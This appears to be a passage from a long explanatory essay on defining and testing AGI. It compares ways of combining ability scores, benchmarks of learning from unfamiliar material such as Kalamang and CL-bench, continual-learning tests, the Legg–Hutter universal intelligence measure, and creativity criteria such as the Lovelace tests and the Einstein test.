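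So a system that keeps good notes could score zero for lasting memory under one scheme and high under the other. The second scheme seems fairer for judging a claim about AGI, as long as the tasks run long enough to expose workarounds that eventually fail. If Clerk can still work well from its notes after three months, it matters little that they are stored in a file.

### How should the scores be combined?

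Suppose Clerk scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on lasting memory, while another system, Ledger, scores 90% on all ten. Both average 90%, but Clerk's lowest score is 0% and Ledger's is 90%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is also 90% for Ledger but 0% for Clerk, because a single zero makes the product zero.

| System | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
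|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, with no lasting memory | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Clerk, with lasting memory at 50% | 95% | 93% | 50% |
| Ledger | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Hendrycks and colleagues use the average but give almost the same example. They say a system that scored 90% overall and 0% on memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

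Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets brilliance in one area pay for helplessness in another. He uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent *p*:

score = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak abilities count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* falls without limit. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 scores 24%, down from its total of 58% in an earlier version of the scores, and GPT-4 scores 7%, down from 27%.

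He also reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. Its score of zero for memory storage should make the mean zero, but he replaces zeros with a tiny number. A number a thousand times smaller would have given 8%. His main figure depends much less on this substitution, and would be about 22% with a true zero.

The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive near zero. Few evaluators could measure an improvement in GPT-5's memory storage from 0% to 1% of the human standard, but it would raise the model's average by a tenth of a point and its geometric mean from 0% to about 39%.

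Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, 10% and 18% in two configurations, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because the percentages measure different things, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed how closely they matched.

A third approach sets a separate threshold for each ability, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes this, and scores each family of abilities by the worst result on any of its sets of tests. Under such rules, a system can fail through bad luck as well as weakness. Suppose a system's true level is one standard error above the threshold on each of ten abilities, and the errors are independent. It has an 84% chance of passing any one test but only about an 18% chance of passing all ten.

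The choice of mean makes no difference to the definition as Hendrycks and colleagues state it. No ability can score above 100%, so under any mean, a system averages 100% only if it scores 100% on every ability. The choice does matter for statements such as "57% of the way to AGI", and for rounding 95% up to 100%, since an average of 95% could mean that one ability is at half the human standard.

The right way to combine scores depends on whether one ability can replace another. Fast reading may make up for patchy knowledge of history, since a system can look things up, but perfect calculus doesn't compensate for forgetting instructions overnight. No single exponent can describe both cases, so the full list of scores is more informative than any of the totals.

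### Are human abilities the right list?

Burnell and colleagues also use ten headings, but not the same ten as *A Definition of AGI*. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. Mathematics has its own heading in *A Definition of AGI*, but Burnell and colleagues treat it as part of reasoning and problem solving. They also give metacognition its own heading, which *A Definition of AGI* does not.

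Two groups of experts divide the mind very differently, which weakens any claim that either list is the natural one. The choice of list also affects the total score, because splitting an ability in two doubles its weight. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 74% if general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally, but 48.5% if those three counted for 5% each. This problem also disappears at a score of 100%, where the weights no longer matter.

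A deeper objection is that the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes how people differ. A few tests can measure a broad ability in people because those who pass them can usually do related tasks too. This may not hold for machines. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and reasoning about other people's beliefs, but none for adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". These all count as on-the-spot reasoning, so a shorter test of that ability could have given GPT-5 anything from zero to full marks.

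Burnell and colleagues concede that some human abilities may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines may have abilities people lack, but reply that their list concerns what a system can accomplish, however it does so. This is a good defence of the list as a set of requirements, because a system that can't do something people can do lacks part of human breadth, whatever the structure of its mind. But evaluators can't infer much from a small sample of tasks, so they need to test many more narrow skills than they would in a person.

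### Is a broad set still a fixed target?

Developers can train a model specifically for the ten listed abilities, as they can for any published test. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time, reword questions, and write similar new ones. Burnell and colleagues ask for held-out questions in varied formats and an independent body to audit the tasks and results.

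These precautions would stop most memorisation and much practice at particular formats, but a developer could still train a system separately on every narrow skill. Under a definition based on performance, this doesn't matter as long as Clerk really can do everything on the list. It matters a great deal to Chollet, because Clerk may be helpless at the first task outside the list. Including learning among the abilities partly answers this objection, provided that the tests require new learning.

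Much of this is still a plan. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. DeepMind launched a public competition to fill these gaps, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced it together with the framework.

### How many people would pass?

A score of 100% in *A Definition of AGI* requires calculus, world history, accurate spelling, a sense of rhythm and the ability to judge musical notes. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this score describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, which is more than having a college degree, and most adults would fall short of it. A blind person would lose the whole 10% for visual processing. If the area scores were combined by taking their minimum or geometric mean, that person would score zero overall, however well they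 did in the other areas.

The Competent level is even more demanding in the range of skills it requires. Hardly anyone matches the median skilled adult in law, programming, Portuguese and accounting all at once.

DeepMind's newer framework uses a less demanding comparison, with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. One of its example profiles is a system above the median on all ten faculties, which DeepMind describes as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately. But if people's scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten. By the same calculation, a system just above the median on every faculty would beat only one person in eleven on all ten.

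Most people would fail this set of tests, as they would Hassabis's Einstein Test. This is a reason not to treat a pass as a necessary sign of general intelligence. Defenders can answer that the definition is for machines. We already know that a blind mathematician can learn, plan and cope with surprises, but a machine's failures may be the only warning that it can't. Others want "AGI" to mark when machines could do what humanity's scientists and engineers do, and they see no problem with a bar that excludes most individuals.

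Both answers are coherent, but under either one AGI no longer means intelligence like an ordinary person's. Anyone who wants to keep that meaning could compare a system with a typical adult who has had suitable training for each task. By that standard, not knowing Portuguese wouldn't count against anyone who could learn it.

### What if the missing ability isn't on the list?

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that the abilities AI lacks are often the ones that leave few traces in behaviour. For example, people notice their own mistakes privately, and an insight happens only once. Such abilities are scarce in the text that developers train on and the benchmarks they report. The researchers suggest these include metacognition, lifelong learning, emotional intelligence and cognitive flexibility, which is the ability to change approach when the current one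 isn't working.

In one example, the researchers asked leading models of late 2025 to write a web application for practising simple chess endings. The models produced a working board with draggable pieces, but usually set up illegal positions, an error that a chess library already in the program could have caught. A novice programmer might have struggled with the board, but would probably have checked that the puzzles worked. The researchers expected later models to avoid this particular failure.

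They also have statistical evidence, which comes from dividing the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes 80% of the time by the length it completes 50% of the time. If a system is equally likely to fail at every moment, this ratio is about 0.3. A lower ratio means that failure becomes less likely as the work goes on, as it might if the worker were learning and repairing mistakes. The ratio is about 0.2 for leading models and 0.04 for people. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, the length completed half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, while the ratio stayed about the same.

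Mineault and colleagues infer that models make fewer mistakes than before but are still worse than people at recovering from them. The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because a group of people with different levels of skill would also have a low ratio. The less skilled tend to drop out early, leaving the more skilled to finish. But the example shows how a gap could go unnoticed when each ability has its own short test.

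Missing abilities can be added to the tests, but every addition changes the threshold, so a company that had met last year's definition could fairly complain. DeepMind's list already includes metacognition and cognitive flexibility. It leaves out creativity as a separate faculty because the researchers doubt that anyone can isolate and score it objectively. Todd suspects that even 100% on the ten abilities would not be enough for AGI, because some important abilities are hard to benchmark.

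### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would give up fixed lists. They reject the assumptions that some permanent set of tasks represents intelligence and that a hidden trait called intelligence explains success. They would instead measure generality, defined as a system's expected performance on tasks drawn from the whole range it might face. Evaluators would take a new sample of tasks each time, so the test could change along with what people use AI for.

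Fresh samples would make memorisation much harder. But someone still has to decide how often each kind of task appears, which raises the same problem as choosing weights. If one task in ten needs lasting memory, Clerk fails those, passes the rest and again scores 90%, because expected performance is an average.

Dhar and colleagues note that two systems with the same average score may differ greatly if one fails at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest, so they also want to know how success changes with difficulty. They call a system more general when its successes are less spread out along the scale of difficulty. But under their formula alone, a system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder is about 32 times as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 10. The formula measures how predictably a system starts to fail as tasks get harder, so a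 claim of AGI would need a separate measure of how difficult a task the system can solve.

### Who sets the threshold?

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) uses several kinds of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supports the claim only under a definition based on task performance. The claim fails under Levels of AGI, the ten-ability definition and Chollet's definition, and can't be settled under the economic definition without evidence that AI is replacing workers. It sounds strong because the comparison with a well-educated adult comes from a demanding definition, but it requires success on only "many" tasks.

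These verdicts are one person's judgments, and Aguilera Briones says other people need to apply the method before anyone relies on it. The more useful part of the method may be its questions about each definition: who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, and who may revise the threshold. DeepMind, for example, builds systems that would be graded under its own frameworks, so the independent audit that Burnell and colleagues recommend is especially important.

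Hendrycks and colleagues let anyone grade a system by hand and leave readers to judge whether the grading is reasonable. This makes the definition easy to apply and hard for any one group to control, but two honest graders may disagree. Rhythm is worth one point out of 100, so a disagreement over whether a system can keep a musical beat could decide whether it counts as AGI.

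## Is learning from unfamiliar material a better criterion?

Once a list of abilities is published, developers know what to train for. An evaluator could instead test whether a system can learn to do something it wasn't trained to do. The evaluator might give it the grammar of an obscure language, the manual for a new machine or the laws of an invented country.

Under this criterion, after the system's training has ended, someone other than its developer chooses the material and writes tasks that depend on it. The system attempts some of the tasks without the material and fails. It then receives the material and attempts similar tasks. It passes if it does about as well as people who have studied the same material. Clerk, the imaginary office system, would fail because it needs thousands of examples to learn even a new invoice code.

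Like Chollet's definition, this criterion tests whether a system can acquire skills, rather than which skills it has. But the evaluator doesn't have to add up everything the developer built in, because the system's attempt without the material shows what it could already do.

### Why should it resist gaming?

The argument has four premises:

1. A developer cannot train a system on material that nobody has chosen yet.
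2. A system that fails the tasks without the material lacks the skill they require.
3. If the system succeeds once it has the material, it got the skill from the material.
4. A system that can learn from material a stranger picked can learn from other material as well.

If all four were true, a pass would show a general ability to learn, and the developer could not have faked it. But each needs qualifying.

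Choosing the material late protects the test only if the material is also new to the model. A developer that trains a model on most of the public web has probably included many of the grammars and manuals an evaluator might pick. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test from the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, was designed to avoid this problem. Experts invented some of the material, such as a legal system for a fictional country, and altered real material, for instance by changing historical events or scientific definitions. They also used very recent or specialised documents, which is the riskiest method because a model may have seen them. As a check, the researchers set the tasks without the material, and the model they tested solved fewer than 1%.

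Failure without the material shows that a model's answers depend on it, but the model may still be using a skill it already had. An experienced judge would also score zero on cases from a fictional country before seeing its laws. She might decide them well after a day's reading, because she already knew how to judge and only had to learn the laws. Dou and colleagues accept this about their own test, saying that the knowledge is new but the model brings the reasoning. The distinction matters more to Chollet than to an employer, since new employees also bring most of their skills with them.

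### Translating Kalamang from one book

The best-known early test of this kind is *Machine Translation from One Book*, by Tanzer and colleagues (2023), in which models had to translate new sentences between English and Kalamang, a recently documented language with virtually no presence on the web. The models received a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences (375 pairs, according to *Cartridges*, 2025). One person who learned from the same materials did better than any of the models.

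The models gained a skill they had lacked, which suggested that they had learned the grammar. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* They split the book into its explanations, which make up about four-fifths of the text, and its translated examples, and gave each part separately to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words and short strings of letters a translation shares with the correct one.

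| Material supplied | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The book's example sentences account for nearly all of the gain. Gemini translated into Kalamang better with the whole book than with the examples alone, but that lead shrank to 0.7 points when the researchers added word-by-word translations to the examples. The explanations alone also helped, apparently because they contain Kalamang words. The share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the material predicted the score well, whichever part of the book the material came from. A small translation program trained only on the example sentences scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book.

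Gemini therefore learned something from the material, but mostly from its examples. The difference between learning from examples and learning from rules would show up on a sentence that depends on a rule and resembles no example. An evaluator can check which parts of the material a model learned from by removing one part, as Aycock and colleagues did, and seeing whether the score falls.

Their result comes from small models from 2024 and a test of 100 short sentences, so it doesn't show that language models can't learn from explanations at all. When the researchers replaced the book's explanations with a structured list of grammatical features, Gemini became slightly better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. Today's much stronger models may also make better use of the explanations. The comparison with a human was shaky too, since the person could have picked up Kalamang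 from the test sentences during the test. Google later had the same person, who was not fluent, rate both a model's translations and their own.

### Invented laws and unfamiliar manuals

CL-bench covers far more kinds of material. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 bodies of material, called contexts. Some contexts contain invented laws or the rules of a new game, and others contain a product manual or a set of experimental data.

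In one task, a user of a drone delivery service wants to send hazardous cargo in gusting wind, and demands that the model use a command that isn't in the manual to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused. But the safe alternative it offered left out the request for airspace clearance that the manual requires, and didn't specify the drone or the destination. The response met two of the four requirements, so it failed the task.

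Ten leading models from late 2025 solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Its successor, GPT-5.2, solved only 18.1%. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how the best systems of December 2026 would perform.

The scores probably understate how much these models learned, because a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every requirement, and the average task has 16.6 requirements. A model that met each requirement independently 92% of the time would solve only about a quarter of such tasks (0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25). Mistakes tend to occur together in the same answers, so GPT-5.1 probably met fewer than 92% of the requirements, but that rate could still be far above its 23.7% score. Some failures also had little to do with learning. About 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers broke a formatting instruction, although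 most of those answers may have had other faults too.

The models scored about 6 points lower on average when they had to work out the rules themselves, by finding a law in experimental data or exploring a simulated environment, than when the task supplied the rules. Tasks that don't supply the rules come closer to requiring a new skill. They make up about a tenth of CL-bench, and a criterion for AGI should probably give them more weight than that.

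Later tests extend the idea to other kinds of material. *CLBench-V* (2026) uses charts, maps, scanned pages and photographs, and separately tests whether a model can find a fact in the material, apply it, and learn something new. The best of six models scored 0.2847 out of 1. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion to CL-bench with 405 tasks based on everyday messages, scattered notes and records of people's activities. An employee has to learn from such material more often than from a tidy manual.

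Developers can train a model on the same type of material as a test uses, even if the test itself hasn't been written yet. Dou and colleagues recommend improving models by training them on documents full of unfamiliar knowledge. Tencent has since reported "solid gains" in context learning for its Hy3 preview model. Methods that leave the model itself unchanged seem to help less. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve existing methods brought limited improvement on CL-bench over giving a model the whole context.

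Training a model on a million invented legal codes might teach it to read carefully in general, or only to read legal codes, so success with unfamiliar material from one author doesn't guarantee success with material from another. Testing the model on something quite different, such as knitting patterns, could show how far the training carries over.

### Does learning have to last?

People use "learning" for three different things a language model might do. Suppose a better version of Clerk reads the new invoice code on Monday.

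With in-context learning, Clerk can apply the code only while the description is in its current input. If Clerk keeps notes, it writes the code in a file, and its harness supplies the file again on Tuesday. With lasting change, the experience alters Clerk's parameters, so on Tuesday it can apply the code without looking anything up. Continual learning is learning that lasts beyond the session and builds up over time. Researchers disagree about whether notes can provide it or whether it requires a change in the parameters.

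The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that models' failure to improve on the job is a huge problem. In his experience, they do many language tasks about half as well as he would like, which is impressive, but they don't get better with feedback as an employee does. He has tried rewriting their instructions, but they improved far less than a person would. He thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small efficiencies as they practise. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting, and reading another child's notes wouldn't replace that practice.

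In December 2025 Patel added an argument based on AI companies paying other firms to build practice environments, in which AI models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel argues that building in these skills beforehand would be pointless if a system that learns like a person were close. A company might reply that it can sell products with these skills now, and that even a good learner benefits from a head start. Patel's observation is therefore better evidence of what current products lack than of how soon the companies will fix it.

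Changing a model's parameters after release is difficult. A model trained only on new material tends to forget old material, which Nguyen counts among the field's few reliable regularities. Developers therefore usually retrain the model on the old data as well. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to a driver who can't learn to parallel park without repeating the whole course. It also compares today's models to Leonard in *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on clues tattooed on his body.

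The main reply to Patel is that a model may not need to update its parameters on the job if it has a good enough written record to consult. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, the amount of text a model can take in at once has been growing about thirtyfold a year, and models are getting much better at using it. A model could eventually take in months of work at once. A commenter on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* points out that a model can also write itself advice, such as where to look first the next time it encounters a certain kind of bug. Developers can train models to write more useful advice, even if the parameters then stay fixed on the job.

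In the CL-bench experiments, every model did worse as the input got longer. Long contexts also differ from the way people store experience. In NVIDIA's example, a student who has forgotten the first word of a lecture still benefits from having attended it. NVIDIA's researchers try to imitate this with a form of test-time training, in which the model adjusts its parameters to the text it is reading. They have tested it on models with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

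For a claim about AGI, where a system stores what it has learned again matters little, as long as it still has the skill later. An evaluator could teach Clerk the invoice code, end the session, give it a month of other work and then test it without supplying the code again. Clerk could use its parameters, notes it had saved itself, or both. If notes can't capture what practice teaches, as with the saxophone, Clerk will do badly and Patel will be right about that skill.

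A system that learned quickly but forgot everything overnight would fail this test, though it might still have general intelligence. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang* compares the condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a person can't form new memories. People with this amnesia can still reason, talk and solve new problems, and few of us would say they lack general intelligence, but most of them could not learn a new job. Lasting learning is therefore plausibly necessary if AGI is defined in economic terms or as having every human ability, but this is less clear under other definitions.

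### Does practice make AI systems better?

Epoch AI tests learning from experience with *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. The player uses a deck of cards to explore a wilderness and can achieve up to 21 objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part used in the test. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), three leading models played up to 30 times. They had the rulebook, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of the games would count.

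The models' scores stayed roughly flat, far below an expert human's 20 objectives. The models rarely experimented, although a good choice of cards can double the achievable score. A strategy guide by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so at that point the models had trouble applying good notes as well as writing them. A later guide with more specific steps helped more.

In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned it because it let players skip most of the strategy the game was supposed to test. Even so, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that the best models now beat the median human player on average and occasionally match the best.

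A high score doesn't prove that a model learned from practice, because it may have played well from the start. AI Engineer (2026), in an account of a conference talk, describes a way to separate the two:

learning gain = score with earlier experience kept − score with the system reset before each task

Epoch AI does something similar by comparing a model given ten playthroughs with one given only two. In July the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra playthroughs in one version of the experiment, and other leading models gained two or three. So models had begun to improve with practice, using notes and summaries of earlier play. A small gain does not necessarily mean that a model learns poorly, since a model that starts near the maximum has little left to learn.

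The setup may also hold the models back. An auditing firm that Epoch AI hired found that the models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. The firm suggested making the models tidy their notes regularly, but Epoch AI refused because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. That is reasonable for a claim about AGI, provided that people in the comparison also manage their own notes.

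A long context can work as well as more elaborate software. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* scores systems on 301 tasks, grouped into six sequences of related tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average gain of 0.241 both in a simple in-context setup and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, but the simple setup cost less.

Training a model to retain new material in its parameters is still mainly a research topic. For example, *SIEVE* (2026) presents a method for putting supplied text into a model's parameters and tests it on Kalamang. As of late 2026, the gains from practice that evaluators can measure in leading models come from the models' contexts and notes.

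### Can a system learn from arbitrary material?

An AGI can't be required to learn from every possible kind of material, because no learner can do that. Suppose an invoice code assigns every type of invoice to account A or account B, and the evaluator treats every possible code as equally likely. Clerk sees three examples. Of all the codes that fit them, exactly half put the next type of invoice in account A and half put it in account B, so even the best learner would be right only half the time, the same as a coin flip. Learning works only because the codes that people invent have patterns, and a good learner expects the right kinds of pattern.

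The evaluator therefore has to draw the material from some distribution, which gives certain kinds of material more weight than others. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed one that favours simplicity. They define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate, such as a game, a maze or an office. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 2^(−10), or about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. An agent scores well by earning rewards in many environments, especially simple ones, without knowing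 beforehand which one it is in.

No developer could train an agent separately for each of infinitely many environments, so the measure seems very hard to game. But nobody can calculate it exactly, because K, like the quantities in Chollet's formula, depends on finding shortest programs. The measure also gives hardly any weight to the particular things people learn. An 8,000-word handbook takes tens of thousands of bits even when well compressed, so an agent's performance in an office that follows the handbook would barely affect its score.

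A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, called the reference machine. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. But a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

A developer could exploit this by choosing a reference machine on which the one-bit program "0" simulates the office where Clerk works, while every other program begins with "1". The office then has a weight of one half, and all other environments share the other half. If Clerk earns nearly the full reward in its office, it gets nearly half the maximum score, although it is hopeless at learning anything new.

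Leike and Hutter (2015) proved a stronger result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Any behaviour a computer could carry out scores as close to the maximum as you like under some reference machine. In their construction, nearly all the weight falls on environments that cut off rewards forever if the agent departs from that behaviour. An agent that is optimal under one machine's weights can also score close to the minimum under another's.

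There is no agreed way to say which reference machines are "natural", which weakens any defence of the measure that relies on choosing a natural one. Nguyen treats formal accounts of intelligence as idealisations to study rather than foundations for the field. A test of AGI would be more honest if the evaluator chose the distribution openly. The evaluator could list the kinds of thing people learn, such as languages, trades, games and bodies of law, and draw from the list at random. Critics could object to the list, as they can to a list of abilities, but the developer would still not know what the system had to learn.

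### Which people, and how fresh?

People can't learn from just anything either. The Kalamang grammar is written for linguists, and most adults would probably learn little from it. If a system fails on material that most people couldn't learn from, that is no evidence against its general intelligence. Evaluators therefore need to know how much people learn from the same material in the same study time.

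Tests of learning from unfamiliar material seldom have good human scores for comparison. CL-bench has none. Dou and colleagues explain that the experts who wrote the material can't fairly take the test, while other people may lack the background to follow it. They suggest giving newcomers to a subject a fixed time to study. Epoch AI did something like this for its board game, paying 15 people $30 an hour for up to 60 hours each. Two dropped out, and all 15 came from the personal and professional networks of the test's creators, so its "median human" is the middle of a small and unusual group.

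This problem is easier to fix here than for broad sets of tests. Few people know law, programming and Portuguese, but evaluators can choose material that most adults with a secondary education can learn in, say, a week. Ordinary people would then pass, so it would be reasonable to treat passing as necessary for general intelligence. It would not be sufficient, because a system could learn well from manuals and still be unable to follow a film.

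Another problem is that publishing a test of learning turns it into a fixed benchmark. The CL-bench data are online, so its fictional laws may already be in the training data of newer models. Kalamang has been used as a test since 2023. *SIEVE* leaves out example questions to avoid leaking them, but anyone who collects text from the web can get the grammar book. The first premise of the argument may therefore be false for a model trained after publication.

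The remedy is to use each body of material only once, which takes a lot of work. CL-bench's experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks, or roughly 10,000 hours for all 500. That is about five years of full-time work for one person, and evaluators would have to repeat it for every new generation of models. Fifty contexts would take a tenth of the time and would be enough to tell a score of 30% from one of 80%, though not 78% from 80%. Evaluators could also use documents published for other purposes, such as new regulations and product manuals, if they check how much these repeat older ones.

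Evaluators who use test material only once can publish it afterwards, along with the answers and the human scores, so that anyone can check the marking. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 can't do this with their hidden games, which they must keep secret for as long as they use them. Another group can't repeat a single-use test on a later model, but it can follow the same procedure with new material. If several groups do this and the system keeps learning about as well as people do, luck and leaks are unlikely to explain its success.

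## Is creative use of what was learned, without further help, a better criterion?

A system could master every handbook an evaluator gave it and never have an idea of its own. Some people therefore judge general intelligence by what a system does with its knowledge. Einstein, for example, used the physics of 1911 to develop a new theory of gravity. On a smaller scale, a cook who has run out of eggs works out what else would hold a cake together.

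A system meets this criterion if, after its training ends, it uses what it has learned to produce something creative without any help from people that an agreed list rules out. The result depends heavily on what counts as creative and which kinds of help the list rules out.

### What counts as creative?

In the best-known account of creativity, *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. A random string of letters is new but worthless. The product of two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before is new and may be useful, but it isn't surprising.

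Boden describes three ways of reaching such ideas. A person can *combine* familiar ideas that nobody had put together before. They can *explore* a space of ideas, such as the melodies that the rules of a musical style allow, and find something that others had missed. Or they can *transform* the space by changing one of its rules, as mathematicians did when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found new geometries.

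She also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to the world. The cook's substitute for eggs is new to the cook, although thousands of others have thought of it. Ordinary people could pass a test that only requires ideas new to the test-taker, but the evaluator would have to show that an AI system didn't find its idea in the training data. Requiring ideas new to the world would remove that problem, but nearly everyone alive would fail.

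### What counts as help?

Suppose Clerk, the imaginary office system, devises a payment scheme that stops a firm's customers from paying late. Before giving Clerk the credit, an evaluator would want to know what people contributed:

- **The problem:** someone noticed that late payment was costing the firm money.
- **A formal statement:** someone set the goal of cutting the average delay below 30 days without losing more than 2% of customers.
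- **The method:** someone suggested adapting discount schemes from other trades.
- **Hints:** someone mentioned that most of the late payers were builders.
- **Feedback:** someone told Clerk that its third draft was better than its second.
- **Selection:** someone picked the one good scheme out of 200.

A claim that a system worked autonomously is hard to assess unless we know which kinds of help were absent. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls OpenAI's 10,000 agents "autonomous" and, in the same sentence, says the company's mathematicians directed them. Both can be true, because the agents may have found every step of the mathematics while people decided what the agents worked on.

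Selecting the best of a system's outputs is a form of help that is easy to overlook. Picking the best of 1,000 outputs takes about as much information as answering ten yes-or-no questions, since 2^10 is 1,024. If Clerk can pick the good scheme itself, for example by simulating the firm's accounts, it has had no help with the selection.

Some messages from people hardly count as help. A person who sends "keep going" every hour without reading the work adds no ideas to it, since a timer could send the same message. They do add persistence, which an independent researcher would have to supply alone.

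### The Lovelace tests

The demand for originality is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She thought it could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He met the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by asking who can be certain that their own original work did not simply grow from a seed planted by teaching. He met the claim that a machine can never surprise us by saying that machines often surprised him. The first reply is stronger, because everyone has had teachers and a standard that ruled out taught work would rule out humans too. Surprise is too weak a standard, since Turing admitted that he was often surprised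 because he had calculated carelessly, and a pocket calculator can surprise someone for the same reason.

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci tried to make Lovelace's demand precise in 2001. A system passes their Lovelace Test if it produces something through a process it can repeat, rather than through a hardware fault, and its designers cannot explain how from their knowledge of its design and data. This rules out programs that only assemble sentences their authors wrote. But the test measures the designers' ignorance as much as the system's creativity. Engineers can seldom explain how billions of parameters produce a particular output, so a language model could pass by making an arithmetic mistake. And if researchers later worked out how a model had composed a fine melody, the model would no longer pass, even though the melody was the same.

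Mark Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 Test (2014) drops the question of explanation. A human evaluator asks for a type of work, such as a story or picture, and sets conditions for it. In one of Riedl's examples, the story must have aliens abduct a boy and a girl save the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee checks that the request is reasonable for an average person, and the evaluator adds conditions until the system fails. Ordinary people can take this test, and new combinations of conditions are hard to prepare for. However, a story can meet every condition and still be dull, and chatbots have been producing such stories for years. The evaluator also supplies the problem and states it exactly.

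### Deutsch on explanations

In his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), the physicist David Deutsch argues that general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations, meaning accounts of what exists and why it behaves as it does. This is more specific than the ability to create stories or pictures. Deutsch also argues that no set of required outputs can specify it.

Deutsch's example is dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies. Suppose someone wants a program that produces a new explanation of it, and gives the programmers a list of acceptable answers. If the program outputs an answer from the list, it has failed, because whoever wrote the list had already created that explanation. Deutsch adds that behaviour isn't necessary for intelligence, since a brain kept alive in a vat with no way to communicate could still think.

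The dark matter argument rules out any test of new explanations that relies on an answer key. People may still be able to recognise a new explanation once it exists, as physics journal editors try to do every week. More fundamentally, Deutsch argues that a success validates only that explanation and doesn't guarantee that the system could create another about something else. The same is true of people, so we look at several pieces of someone's work. A criterion based on creativity should therefore require several successes in different fields.

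### The 1911 test

To pass Demis Hassabis's Einstein Test, a system trained only on what was known in 1911 must produce one particular explanation, general relativity. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said in February, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. The test partly avoids Deutsch's argument, because the evaluators know the answer but the system, in principle, does not. They can also check a candidate theory against a fact known in 1911, that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity accounts for the difference.

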